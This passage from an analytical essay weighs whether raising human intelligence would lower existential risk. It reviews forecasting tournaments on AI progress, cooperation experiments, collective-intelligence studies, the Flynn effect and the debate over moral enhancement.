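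Benson-Tilsen accepts that very able people can deceive themselves, and cites the writer Upton Sinclair's observation that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. But Benson-Tilsen argues that self-deception is a matter of degree. People easily persuade themselves not to worry about an abstract danger 20 years away, but hardly anyone steps off a roof believing they can fly. Understanding a danger makes it harder to deceive oneself about it. For example, a person who knows how HIV spreads will recoil from a used needle, even though the virus is invisible.

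This is the most persuasive part of Benson-Tilsen's case, and studies of partisanship do little to weaken it, because a voter who is wrong about gun control suffers almost no personal harm, while a developer who is wrong about superintelligence dies with everybody else. The needle example also shows a limit to the argument. Nearly everyone fears an HIV-contaminated needle, including people who could never have discovered the virus, because scientists established how HIV spreads and others taught it. Able people still dispute the effects of superintelligence, and a developer can adopt the more comfortable view without making any obvious mistake.

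Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI's long-run outcome would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction. They continue their research anyway, which suggests that people can recognize a danger without stopping, and that whether they stop depends heavily on incentives.

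Benson-Tilsen describes another mechanism that does not require developers to change their own minds. Developers can now dismiss warnings as coming from clever people who don't understand AI. That would be harder if a great many people who were clearly more capable and better informed nearly all called the work lethal. The argument assumes that these people would agree. The climate survey gives reason to doubt this, although its participants were members of the public, not specialists.

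### Predicting events

Forecasting tournaments test judgement more directly than puzzles do, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers and colleagues studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events in world politics over two years. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so confident mistakes received the worst scores.

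More intelligent people made more accurate forecasts. Accuracy correlated at 0.23 with scores on a test of abstract reasoning and at about 0.2 with political knowledge. It correlated more strongly with what people did, at 0.30 for time spent on a question and 0.49 for how often they revised their forecasts. Part of the 0.49 comes from the scoring method, since anyone who updates a forecast close to the deadline has more news to go on. The participants were also more intelligent than average, which narrows the range of scores and probably makes intelligence look less important than it is.

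The best performers, whom the organisers called superforecasters, were intelligent but not exceptionally so. In the book *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner say that ordinary participants scored higher on intelligence and knowledge tests than about 70% of the population, and superforecasters higher than about 80%. Superforecasters stood out more for their open-mindedness and steady effort. Chang and colleagues found in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) that a training course lasting under an hour made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate in each of four years.

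This is the clearest evidence that intelligence improves foresight of any kind, and it supports a weak version of Bostrom's premise. But most of the questions were about possible events within the next year or so, such as an election result or a border clash, which had many historical precedents. Bostrom's argument requires people who can foresee something that has never happened.

### Predicting AI

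*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers for several months in 2022. Participants first estimated the risks on their own, then discussed their estimates in teams. They had a financial incentive to write persuasive arguments.

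The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, the danger that matters most to Bostrom's argument. AI specialists put that chance at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Both groups were intelligent, informed and motivated to be right, but at least one had to be badly wrong, and intelligence was not enough to show either of them which.

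Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, but some questions had earlier deadlines, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked those in 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. Superforecasters had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of about 10%, and specialists about 25%. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Participants who did well on the near-term questions overall were no more or less worried about extinction than the others.

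The writer Benjamin Todd found the same order when scoring 18 months of later forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the general public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had passed $100 billion by July. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he too predicted a score of only 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

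Surprisingly, superforecasters did only about as well as the public, although they outscore most of the public on intelligence tests and have excellent records in other subjects. One likely explanation is that the habits that win geopolitical tournaments failed here. Good forecasters start with how often similar things have happened and expect little to change, which works well for coups and elections but badly for a technology that keeps improving on its previous results. Specialists' knowledge of AI seems to have mattered more than general forecasting skill.

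The executives' accurate forecasts are weak evidence of foresight. They raise money by predicting rapid progress, so they would have made optimistic forecasts anyway, and this time progress was rapid. Forecasting AI's abilities well also doesn't mean judging its dangers well, since a person can expect superintelligence soon and think it harmless. But anyone who expects it much too late will also prepare too late, and most of the clever people who made forecasts erred in that direction.

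### Minds beyond the range of the studies

Few, if any, of the people in these studies were as intelligent as the people whom advocates of enhancement hope to produce. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, so a random sample of 1,000 adults would contain one or two of them. A sample would need more than 30,000 people to be likely to include one person above 160. Student samples also leave out most of the lower half of the IQ range.

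Some benefits of intelligence continue to increase even within the top 1%. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow's *Creativity and occupational accomplishments among intellectually precocious youths* (2005) reports how people who had scored in the top 1% for their age at 13 were doing at 33. Those in the top quarter of this group had earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter. But these are mostly technical and academic achievements, and a patent doesn't show whether its holder judged the invention's risks well.

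Advocates of human intelligence amplification expect the trend to steepen. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, a LessWrong post, gives increasing returns to higher intelligence as a main reason for preferring strong methods to weak ones. Perhaps sound judgement requires doing several things at once, such as holding a long argument in mind while searching it for flaws, and people below a certain level of intelligence can't do that. Tests on students would then show almost no benefit from intelligence unless some of the students were above that level. The trend could instead flatten if judgement depends mostly on temperament and teaching. Benson-Tilsen concedes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that nobody understands the extremes of cognitive performance, and lists this as one reason to think enhancement is risky.

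Being exceptional is also different from growing up among people with the same ability. A gifted child today often goes to a school designed for others and learns from adults who reason less well. If thousands of enhanced children learned from one another, they might develop better habits of judgement than any isolated genius has, but they might also pick up one another's mistakes. Researchers can't tell which is more likely by studying individuals.

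### Very able people who work on other things

A comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2* offers some evidence from the high end of the intelligence range. The commenter, who estimated their own IQ at 145, pointed out that about 11 million people should have a higher one, and that almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, were trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Ten years earlier they might not have heard of the risk, but by 2026 that could no longer explain their inaction. The commenter concluded that "strategic competence", meaning the ability to see which problems matter most and what to do about them, hardly increases with intelligence. If so, enhancement would leave humanity's main weakness as it is while creating more and harder strategic problems.

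The reader also mentioned how long it had taken anyone to write down some very obvious strategic arguments. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, suggests why strategic competence might be rare. People get little or no feedback from reality on high-level strategy, so they have to rely on one another's opinions to tell good work from bad. Someone who devotes a career to the wrong problem may never find out, unlike a mathematician whose proof has failed.

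The figure of 11 million is too high. It comes from applying a bell curve with an average of 100 to the whole world, but test makers set that average in rich, healthy countries. With a world average of 90, the number falls to about one million. The reader's later estimates, made with help from chatbots and based on uncertain national data, came to several million. The argument holds with any of these figures, because far fewer people work on AI risk.

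A more serious weakness is that the reader makes no comparison with people of ordinary intelligence, almost none of whom work on AI risk either. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 people work on it full time and that half of them have IQs above 145. Using the reader's figure of 11 million people with IQs that high, about one in 22,000 of them would work on AI risk, compared with about one in 16 million of everybody else. They would be some 700 times as likely to work on it, even though almost none of them did. Some of that difference would come from employers choosing clever applicants rather than from foresight. But the reader's observation cannot show that strategic competence is unrelated to intelligence, though it does suggest that high intelligence is nowhere near sufficient for it.

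*What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?*, another LessWrong post, makes the same point about two young people of roughly Tao's ability whom the author knows of, and expresses regret that neither was "sane enough" to have started on alignment. But neglect of AI risk is evidence of poor judgement only to someone who already believes the risk is high. A brilliant person may have considered the danger and judged it small, as most superforecasters did, or may accept it and doubt that they could help.

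In reply, Benson-Tilsen grants much of the objection. Strategic competence, like deep philosophical ability, understanding of other people, skill at organising large groups, and wisdom, might require high intelligence combined with other traits that are rare and unknown. More intelligence would still greatly increase what people with those traits could achieve. It could also partly compensate for lacking them, but only inefficiently and with the right ideas to learn from.

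If this reply were true, it would favour enhancement, as some invented figures show. Suppose strategic competence needs an IQ above 145 and a set of traits that one person in 1,000 has, regardless of IQ. Then about 11,000 of the reader's 11 million people above 145 would qualify today. If everyone gained 30 points, about 1.3 billion people would be above 145 and about 1.3 million would qualify. The reply fits the observation that brilliant strategists are rare, but until somebody identifies the traits, it would fit almost any observation of that kind. The people who qualified also might not outweigh the far larger number who gained only intelligence. Benson-Tilsen infers that society should look for ways to foster the other traits too, for instance through better parenting.

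A commenter on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* disputes the starting point, arguing that plenty of people already realise that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but have no way to coordinate the rest of the world. If that is right, strategists are less scarce than they seem, and having more of them would help mainly if more intelligent people were also better at reaching and keeping agreements.

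## Whether more intelligent groups and societies cooperate better

People who agree that something is dangerous may still do it if each of them gains by going ahead while the others hold back. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) used it in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* to test whether intelligent people cooperate more. Their players earned the following points, which were worth money.

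| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 48 each | 12 for you, 50 for the other |
| **You defect** | 50 for you, 12 for the other | 25 each |

If the other player cooperates, you earn 50 by defecting and 48 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you earn 25 by defecting and 12 by cooperating. Anyone who plays once and cares only about points should therefore defect. Two perfectly intelligent players of this kind will earn 25 each, although they could have earned 48 each by cooperating, and more intelligence would not help them because neither has made a mistake.

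Many people cooperate, but it is unclear whether more intelligent people do so more often. *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, a blog post by Collins, quotes a suspicion that intelligence is more useful for defecting than for cooperating, because defecting takes trickery. One laboratory experiment, reported in *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*, supports this. But Proto and colleagues describe a study of a different game, in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. Players with higher IQs sent more. As receivers, they also returned more to generous partners and less to stingy ones.

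### When the game repeats

Cooperation can pay if the same two players are likely to meet again. Suppose both follow a strategy called "grim", which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever. Let δ be the chance of another round after each one. A player who always cooperates expects 48 + 48δ + 48δ² and so on, which adds up to 48/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 50 once and 25 in every later round. Cooperation can hold if

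48/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08

An 8% chance of another round is therefore enough to make cooperation worthwhile with a partner who plays grim. But if the partner always defects, the cooperator loses 13 points in the opening round. The table shows how common grim players must be, if everybody else always defects, for playing grim to earn more than always defecting. It also shows what happens if mutual cooperation earns less than 48.

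| Points each for mutual cooperation | Lowest δ at which cooperation can hold | Share of grim players needed at δ = 0.5 | Share needed at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.08 | 38% | 16% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 72% | 27% |
| 32 | 0.72 | Cannot hold | 81% |

Cooperating is reasonable only for players who expect enough cooperation from others, and mutual defection remains stable even where cooperation would leave everyone better off. Intelligence could help players give more weight to later rounds, see that a partner's defection is a response to their own, or carry out a strategy more reliably. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), people in experiments cooperate more in repeated games than in single ones, and more often as the chance of another round rises.

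### Experiments with players of differing intelligence

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, combined the results of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points on their university's average SAT score. However, Jones did not have the players' own scores, and students at selective universities differ from others in more than intelligence. For example, they tend to come from richer families and may expect their fellow students to be trustworthy.

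Proto and colleagues avoided much of this problem by sorting students within one university, Warwick. The students took an abstract reasoning test and returned two days later. Without knowing it, they joined a group whose members had all scored relatively high or relatively low. They then spent 45 minutes playing a series of repeated games, each with a new partner and a 75% chance of continuing after every round. In all, 792 students took part, across several games and ways of forming the groups.

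In the first five games, the two groups cooperated about equally often. Later, the high scorers came to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%. The two groups gave similar answers when asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, so the high scorers do not appear to have been kinder. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was generally low in both groups, except in one high-scoring session. Intelligence seems to have helped people cooperate mainly when conditions favoured it.

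The groups also did equally well at the stag hunt, a game in which two players earn 48 each if both hunt a stag, a player who hunts a hare always earns 25, and a player who hunts a stag alone earns nothing. Once both players are hunting the stag, neither is tempted to switch, because a player who switches to the hare earns less. High and low scorers alike soon settled on the stag and kept hunting it.

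### Slips and strategies

Proto and colleagues think most of the difference in the prisoner's dilemma came from players failing to carry out their own strategies. Low scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, gaining two extra points but losing many more later. The researchers compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule correctly but forget to apply it.

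Small differences in reliability add up over a game. If two grim players each have a 1% chance of slipping in any round, they have a 92% chance of getting through four rounds, the average length of a game in the experiment, without a slip. If each slips 5% of the time, that chance is 66%. Each breakdown also leads both players to expect less cooperation from their next partner.

A more recent experiment prevented players from making mistakes in carrying out their strategies. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, had 394 American students choose a complete strategy from a list of ten before each game, and a computer then carried it out. Under these conditions, cognitive ability did not predict cooperation, but it did predict how deeply players reasoned about one another. Shallow reasoners chose a strategy as if the others were picking at random, while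 deeper reasoners predicted what shallow reasoners would do and responded to that. Deeper reasoning does not necessarily favour cooperation, since a person who expects others to defect has good reason to do the same.

This limits how far the Warwick result applies to governments and companies, which already have lawyers, written procedures and second signatures to catch mistakes. An organisation with staff of ordinary ability may carry out a treaty reliably if it wants to. Greater intelligence could still matter in a crisis, when a few tired people have to decide within hours.

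The high scorers at Warwick already cooperated up to 90% of the time, so even much more intelligent people would have had little room to do better in that game. It is unknown whether such people would do better in a harder game, where the rewards of cooperation are smaller or less obvious.

### Players of unequal ability

Enhancement would not reach everybody at once, so enhanced people would have to cooperate with less able people. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied a mild version of this with 214 people in Heidelberg. Some played in groups of similar ability and others in mixed groups.

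Mixing high and low scorers raised cooperation and earnings overall. In roughly the first half of a session, low scorers who played among themselves cooperated about 22% less often than mixed groups did, and they never closed the gap. High scorers who played among themselves cooperated about 10% more often than mixed groups at first, but the difference later disappeared. Low scorers apparently learned to cooperate from high scorers. But high scorers earned less in mixed groups than among themselves, and they became less willing to resume cooperating after a partner defected.

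This is good news for a world in which only some people are enhanced, but those players did not know how able their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) found that telling players about one another's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners were less able. In another game, where players had to settle on one of two outcomes that each favoured a different player, more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred, at least when the two payoffs were not very unequal.

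If one country enhanced its citizens and a rival did not, the enhancement would be hard to hide. Each government would know which side had the more capable negotiators, and this might damage trust more than it does in laboratory games played for a few euros. Enhancement that spread evenly between countries would avoid at least this problem.

### Groups with a common goal

Members of a research team or a cabinet may want the same thing and still work together badly, because one person talks over the rest or nobody passes on what they know. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether some groups are generally better at working together than others, just as some people do well on most mental tests.

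Across two studies, the researchers gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a variety of tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in one study and 44% in the other. This factor correlated only weakly (0.15) with the average intelligence of a group's members, and somewhat more strongly (0.26) with how well they could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Among groups whose speaking turns were recorded, those in which a few people did most of the talking scored worse.

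The difference between 0.15 and 0.26 is small for a sample of fewer than 200 groups, although people have often cited this study as evidence that a group's intelligence has little to do with its members' intelligence. Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, repeated the work in three studies with 312 people. Members' IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, compared with about 2% for a correlation of 0.15. The tasks may explain part of this, since Bates and Gupta's were closer to ordinary IQ tests.

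*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a later and much larger analysis that Woolley also worked on, covered 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How the group worked together predicted this factor best, followed by the skill of the individual members. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) described the group's way of working as about twice as important as individual skill.

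The analysis is less independent than its size suggests. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that all 22 of its studies were the researchers' own, and that it left out published work by others, most of which had reached different conclusions. Rowe and colleagues tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. Individual and collective intelligence both predicted students' marks for group assignments, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.47. Some of the original researchers have also moved away from a simple one-factor model. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed a data set of the same size and favoured a model with three factors under a general one.

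Individual intelligence probably helps groups that share a goal, but how much depends heavily on the task. Work on the control problem is more like the reasoning tasks in Bates and Gupta than like brainstorming, so the ability of a team's members should matter a good deal. But if the way a group works matters as much as Riedl and colleagues believe, there are easier ways to improve its performance than raising its members' intelligence. Woolley and colleagues remark that it seems much easier to raise a group's intelligence, for example with better tools for working together, than a person's. None of these experiments shows whether an intelligent group would keep a promise to a rival.

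### A century of rising test scores

Small laboratory groups are very different from whole societies, but the historical rise in IQ scores is a rough experiment at the larger scale. Average scores rose by about three points a decade over at least the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, note that genetic change is too small to explain the trend, so better living conditions and schooling probably account for much of it. Over a century, the rise is about 30 points, which is the low end of what advocates of human intelligence amplification hope for.

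The psychologist Steven Pinker drew an optimistic conclusion from this in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argued that people used to abstract reasoning find it easier to step outside their own point of view, and that the growth of this habit helped to reduce violence and extend rights to women, minorities and children. He cited Jones's work on cooperation to suggest that a society may become more cooperative as it gets smarter. If Pinker is right, one large rise in intelligence has already helped to make humanity gentler.

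One objection is that people may have become better at taking tests without becoming much more intelligent. Taken literally, a 30-point rise means that half of today's population would have counted as gifted a century ago, which is hard to believe. Giangrande and colleagues examined the scores of 1,187 children in and around Louisville, Kentucky, collected between 1957 and 1999. If general ability alone had risen, the tests that depend on it most should have shown the largest gains. The gains did not follow this pattern closely, as puzzle scores rose more than expected and verbal scores rose less.

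Other studies support this. In Austria, test scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different abilities weakened, which *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* attributes to people becoming more specialised. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* adds that a test often does not measure quite the same thing in two generations, so equal scores may not mean equal ability. But Giangrande and colleagues warn that weaker correlations alone do not show whether average general ability has risen or fallen.

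This objection weakens the comparison with enhancement more than it weakens Pinker's argument, which needs only a rise in abstract reasoning, where the gains have tended to be largest. But a genetic method that raised general ability would change people differently from a century of schooling, and might not bring the same moral benefits. Schools also teach history, languages and how to get along with strangers, any of which could have made people more tolerant regardless of any change in their scores.

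A more serious difficulty for anyone concerned with extinction is that the same decades produced nuclear weapons. Scores were already rising when the Second World War killed tens of millions of people. The great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945, but historians have many explanations, including trade, democracy, the memory of two world wars and fear of the weapons themselves. We have only one world to observe, so nobody can say how much of the peace came from better reasoning. Daily life can also become less violent while the worst possible war becomes far more destructive, and existential risk depends mostly on the worst case.

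The trend has since weakened, and in places reversed. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* mentions evidence of falling scores in 13 countries, and Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, report a decline in reasoning among German students. If intelligence drives moral progress, such countries should eventually fall behind others in tolerance or peacefulness. The declines are probably too small and too recent for anyone to detect this effect among everything else that affects politics.

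### Comparing countries

Countries with higher average test scores tend to be richer and better governed. The economics website Econlib, in a summary of Jones's work, gives a correlation of 0.8 between a country's average IQ and the logarithm of its income per person. In one analysis by Jones and W. Joel Schneider, each additional point of national average IQ was associated with about 6% more output per person. The economist Niklas Potrafke reported in *Intelligence and Corruption* (2012) that countries with higher scores had less corruption.

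If the 6% were an effect of intelligence, a gain of 30 points would make a country almost six times as rich, since 1.06 to the power 30 is about 5.7. But money also raises scores, because a rich country can feed its children well, protect them from disease and lead, and keep them in school for longer. The Flynn effect shows that such changes can raise a country's average a lot within a few generations. Good government helps with all of them, so a well-run country would have both high incomes and high scores even if intelligence had no effect on how it was run.

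North and South Korea show that institutions can make a large difference to a country's wealth without any initial difference in people's ability. Koreans on both sides of the border shared a history and culture until 1945, and the South is now many times richer. South Koreans would probably score higher on an intelligence test today, but that would not show that higher intelligence had produced their government.

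The data are also poor. Much of this research relies on a list of national IQs that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002. They had test results for only 81 of the 185 countries and estimated the rest from neighbouring ones. Many of the results came from small, unrepresentative samples. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues later reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many with higher scores. A test can also measure different things in different countries, as it can in different generations, because children who have never seen an abstract-shape puzzle are at a disadvantage. Neighbouring countries share climate, trade and colonial history, so even perfect scores from all 185 countries would not be 185 independent observations.

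The comparison between countries therefore adds very little to the experiments. It is compatible with intelligence having a large effect on institutions or no effect. It also concerns how people behave inside a state that can punish them, whereas agreements about existential risk are often between states, with no world authority above them.

### An AI race as a repeated game

Developers racing to build superintelligence resemble players in a prisoner's dilemma, in that each may prefer a slow race to a fast one but want to be ahead in either. The laboratory results are encouraging, but cooperation in those games depended on later rounds in which a betrayed player could retaliate, and this is where the race resembles them least. If whoever gets ahead stays ahead, a defector earns 50 points in every later round instead of falling back to 25. Defection then earns more than cooperation, which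 yields 48 points a round, however likely another round is, and a more intelligent developer would only see this sooner.

The payoffs in a real race are also unclear, because the winner might lose control of the system and die with everyone else. Suppose the chance of that is q and death counts as zero points. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 50 × (1 − q) and restraint is worth 48, so restraint is the better choice once q is above 4%. If the prize is 200 points instead of 50, q must be above 76%. The median AI researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave 5%. A developer who accepted that estimate would hold back when the prize is 50 points and race when it is 200. Many people would count their own death as far worse than zero, which lowers both thresholds.

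If every developer believed that q was close to 100%, nobody would want to win the race. It would stop being a prisoner's dilemma and become something like a stag hunt, where players of high and low ability cooperated equally well. If greater intelligence improves foresight enough, it might therefore help cooperation most by helping people agree on how dangerous the technology is. Agreement would not be quite enough, because a developer who is sure that a rival will go ahead faces the same danger either way and gains nothing by holding back.

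When only a few developers are racing, they can watch one another closely, and people cooperate more when others can see what they do. But a single defector may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If five developers each independently have a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 59%. If enhancement raised each developer's reliability to 95%, that chance would rise to 77%. But a more intelligent humanity would also contain more people able to become developers, and with ten developers at 95%, the chance would fall back to 60%.

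The greatest difference between these experiments and the development of superintelligence may be the time available to learn. The high scorers at Warwick did not start out more cooperative than the low scorers. They became so over many games, in which a betrayal cost a few pence and players could start again with a new partner. Developers of superintelligence may have to get an agreement right the first time, without that practice.

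## Whether greater intelligence without better values is dangerous

A clever person who wants to do great harm poses a different problem from the players in the cooperation experiments, who wanted points, or the AI developers in a race, who presumably want to live. Neither better foresight nor a better treaty would change that person's mind. Persson and Savulescu argue that cognitive enhancement makes this problem worse unless people's morals also improve.

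### The perils argument

Persson and Savulescu start from the claim that harm is much easier to do than good. They point out that most of their readers could drive a car into a crowd on any day, but few will ever have the chance to save as many lives, because a rescue requires a threat that the rescuer happens to be able to stop. They compare a human life to a house of cards. It depends on many conditions, and a killer has to remove only one of them, while nobody can secure them all. Similarly, a superpower could permanently end worthwhile life on Earth, but no act could guarantee that it continues forever.

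Their next premise is that as knowledge grows, more people become able to cause mass harm. In the mid-twentieth century, a few governments gained the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect many more people, perhaps millions, to gain such power this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism.

Persson and Savulescu also think that human morals suit an older way of life. According to *Summary of Unfit for the Future* (2015), people evolved in small, close-knit groups with primitive tools. They therefore care most about the near future and a few people close to them, and respond poorly to the suffering of large numbers. They are reluctant to do harm, but this reluctance largely doesn't extend to people outside their group. Persson and Savulescu give the killings in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s as examples of hostility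 to outsiders flaring up.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu conclude that faster growth of knowledge is dangerous unless morals improve as quickly. They doubt that moral education alone will be enough, because they think morals have improved little since Confucius and Socrates compared with technology. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that humanity's future depends on urgently finding ways to improve human moral motivation.

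The argument covers both a few malicious people and a short-sighted majority, and these problems need different remedies. A slightly kinder electorate might do more about climate change, but it would not stop a lone bioterrorist.

### How many people could make the weapon

Suppose that one person in a million would use a catastrophic weapon if they could make one, and that being able to make it has nothing to do with wanting to use it. If n people can make the weapon, the chance that at least one of them would use it is

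1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

The table compares this with a world in which moral enhancement has made such people ten times rarer.

| People able to make the weapon | Risk if one in a million would use it | Risk if one in ten million would |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A tenfold moral improvement offsets a tenfold rise in the number of people who can make the weapon, but strong enhancement could raise that number much further. Suppose making the weapon takes an IQ above 145, plus training and equipment that a fixed share of such people have. If everyone gained 30 points, the share of people above 145 would rise from about one in 740 to about one in six, an almost 120-fold increase. To keep the risk the same, either moral enhancement would have to make willing users almost 120 times rarer, or defenders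 with the same extra intelligence would have to stop more than 99% of the attacks that would succeed today.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for nuclear weapons, because greater intelligence doesn't give anyone access to plutonium. They fit engineered pathogens better, because lack of knowledge is a larger part of what stops people from making them.

Intelligence might also make people less willing to do harm. People with higher test scores commit fewer crimes on average, but this may not hold for biological attacks, since much crime is impulsive and a biological attack might take years of planning. An essay in Slate cites Ted Kaczynski, the Harvard-educated mathematician who became the Unabomber, and argues that terrorists who want to save nature from humanity often understand the environmental facts well, so correcting their beliefs would not stop them. It also suggests that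 enhancement could help malicious people find better ways to kill.

### The price of caution

Critics objected that this fear of knowledge would itself put humanity in danger. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, the ethicist Elizabeth Fenton found it hard not to read the argument as advice to slow science down until moral enhancement is better understood. Persson and Savulescu had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and thought it would be almost crazy to enter. Fenton replied that the gain looks small only to people who already live well, and that someone facing disease or crop failure may have far more to win.

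Fenton also thought that refusing enhancement could be more dangerous than pursuing it. Finding a remedy for climate change might require more capable scientists, and adopting it might require smarter politicians. Slowing science would also delay moral enhancement, which requires much more research. Gordon and Ragonese make the same objection in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*.

Persson and Savulescu deny wanting to halt anything. They would let cognitive enhancement speed up research, and would direct some of that research towards moral enhancement. They add that they called scientific progress worse only "in one respect". But their 2008 paper also calls the growth of knowledge bad on the whole, so Fenton had some reason to read it as she did.

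They also give special weight to even a slight risk of a major catastrophe. Most people who worry about extinction would agree, but this does not by itself count against enhancement, because more knowledge makes some slight risks, such as an asteroid strike, easier to prevent.

The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, rejects even the premise that it is easier to do harm than good. To show how quickly people can kill, Persson and Savulescu had cited a gunman who murdered 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. Harris responds with the example of Jasper Schuringa, who in 2009 helped overpower a fellow passenger trying to blow up an aircraft carrying 290 people. He also cites vaccination, which eradicated smallpox after the disease had killed hundreds of millions of people. Persson and Savulescu reply that the final eradication campaign took ten years and had to reach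 every country, whereas attackers could start an epidemic by releasing the virus in major airports.

Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument about extinction, because defenders have to succeed every time. Harris is more persuasive about accidents. He repeats the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have global village idiots. Moral enhancement would do little to stop a well-meaning person from making a disastrous mistake, but cognitive enhancement might. The Slate essay makes a similar point, noting that people with higher IQs tend to live longer and perhaps make fewer dangerous errors.

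Nobody knows how much existential risk comes from malice and how much from error. The main worry with superintelligence is error, since hardly any developer wants to kill everyone, and this counts in favour of enhancement. But more capable people also attempt more dangerous things. If enhancement halved the chance of a fatal mistake in each project but tripled the number of projects, the total danger would still rise by about half.

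### Reasoning as a road to better morals

Harris thinks that education and clearer thinking are the best means of moral improvement. Racial prejudice, for example, unlike a fear of spiders, usually includes false beliefs about other people and careless generalisations, which evidence can correct. Harris credits education, public disapproval and law with greatly reducing racism over the past century.

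Persson and Savulescu accept that knowledge helps but doubt that it is enough. A person can know that racism is false and still feel hostile to foreigners. People often fail to do what they believe is right, as Harris admits. It is unclear how greater intelligence would help someone who already knows what to do.

In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), Adam Carter and Emma Gordon question whether cognitive enhancement can be separated from moral enhancement. They argue that some moral goods are essential to thinking well, so anyone who sets out to improve a person's mind must partly aim at those goods too. This may be true of enhancement in the broad sense, which includes good judgement, but a gene that raises IQ scores need not bring any moral goods with it.

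The historical evidence is encouraging but weak. In the article the Oxford Martin School reproduces, journalist Ronald Bailey notes that England's yearly murder rate fell from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6, while Western incomes and knowledge grew enormously. But most of that fall came before IQ scores rose in the twentieth century, and policing, courts and stronger governments may explain much of it.

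The Warwick experiments are sounder evidence on a narrower point. The high scorers cooperated more but did not appear to be kinder, so intelligence can make people behave better when good behaviour benefits them, without improving their motives. Good behaviour does not benefit someone whose goal is mass murder.

### Whether anyone can improve morals directly

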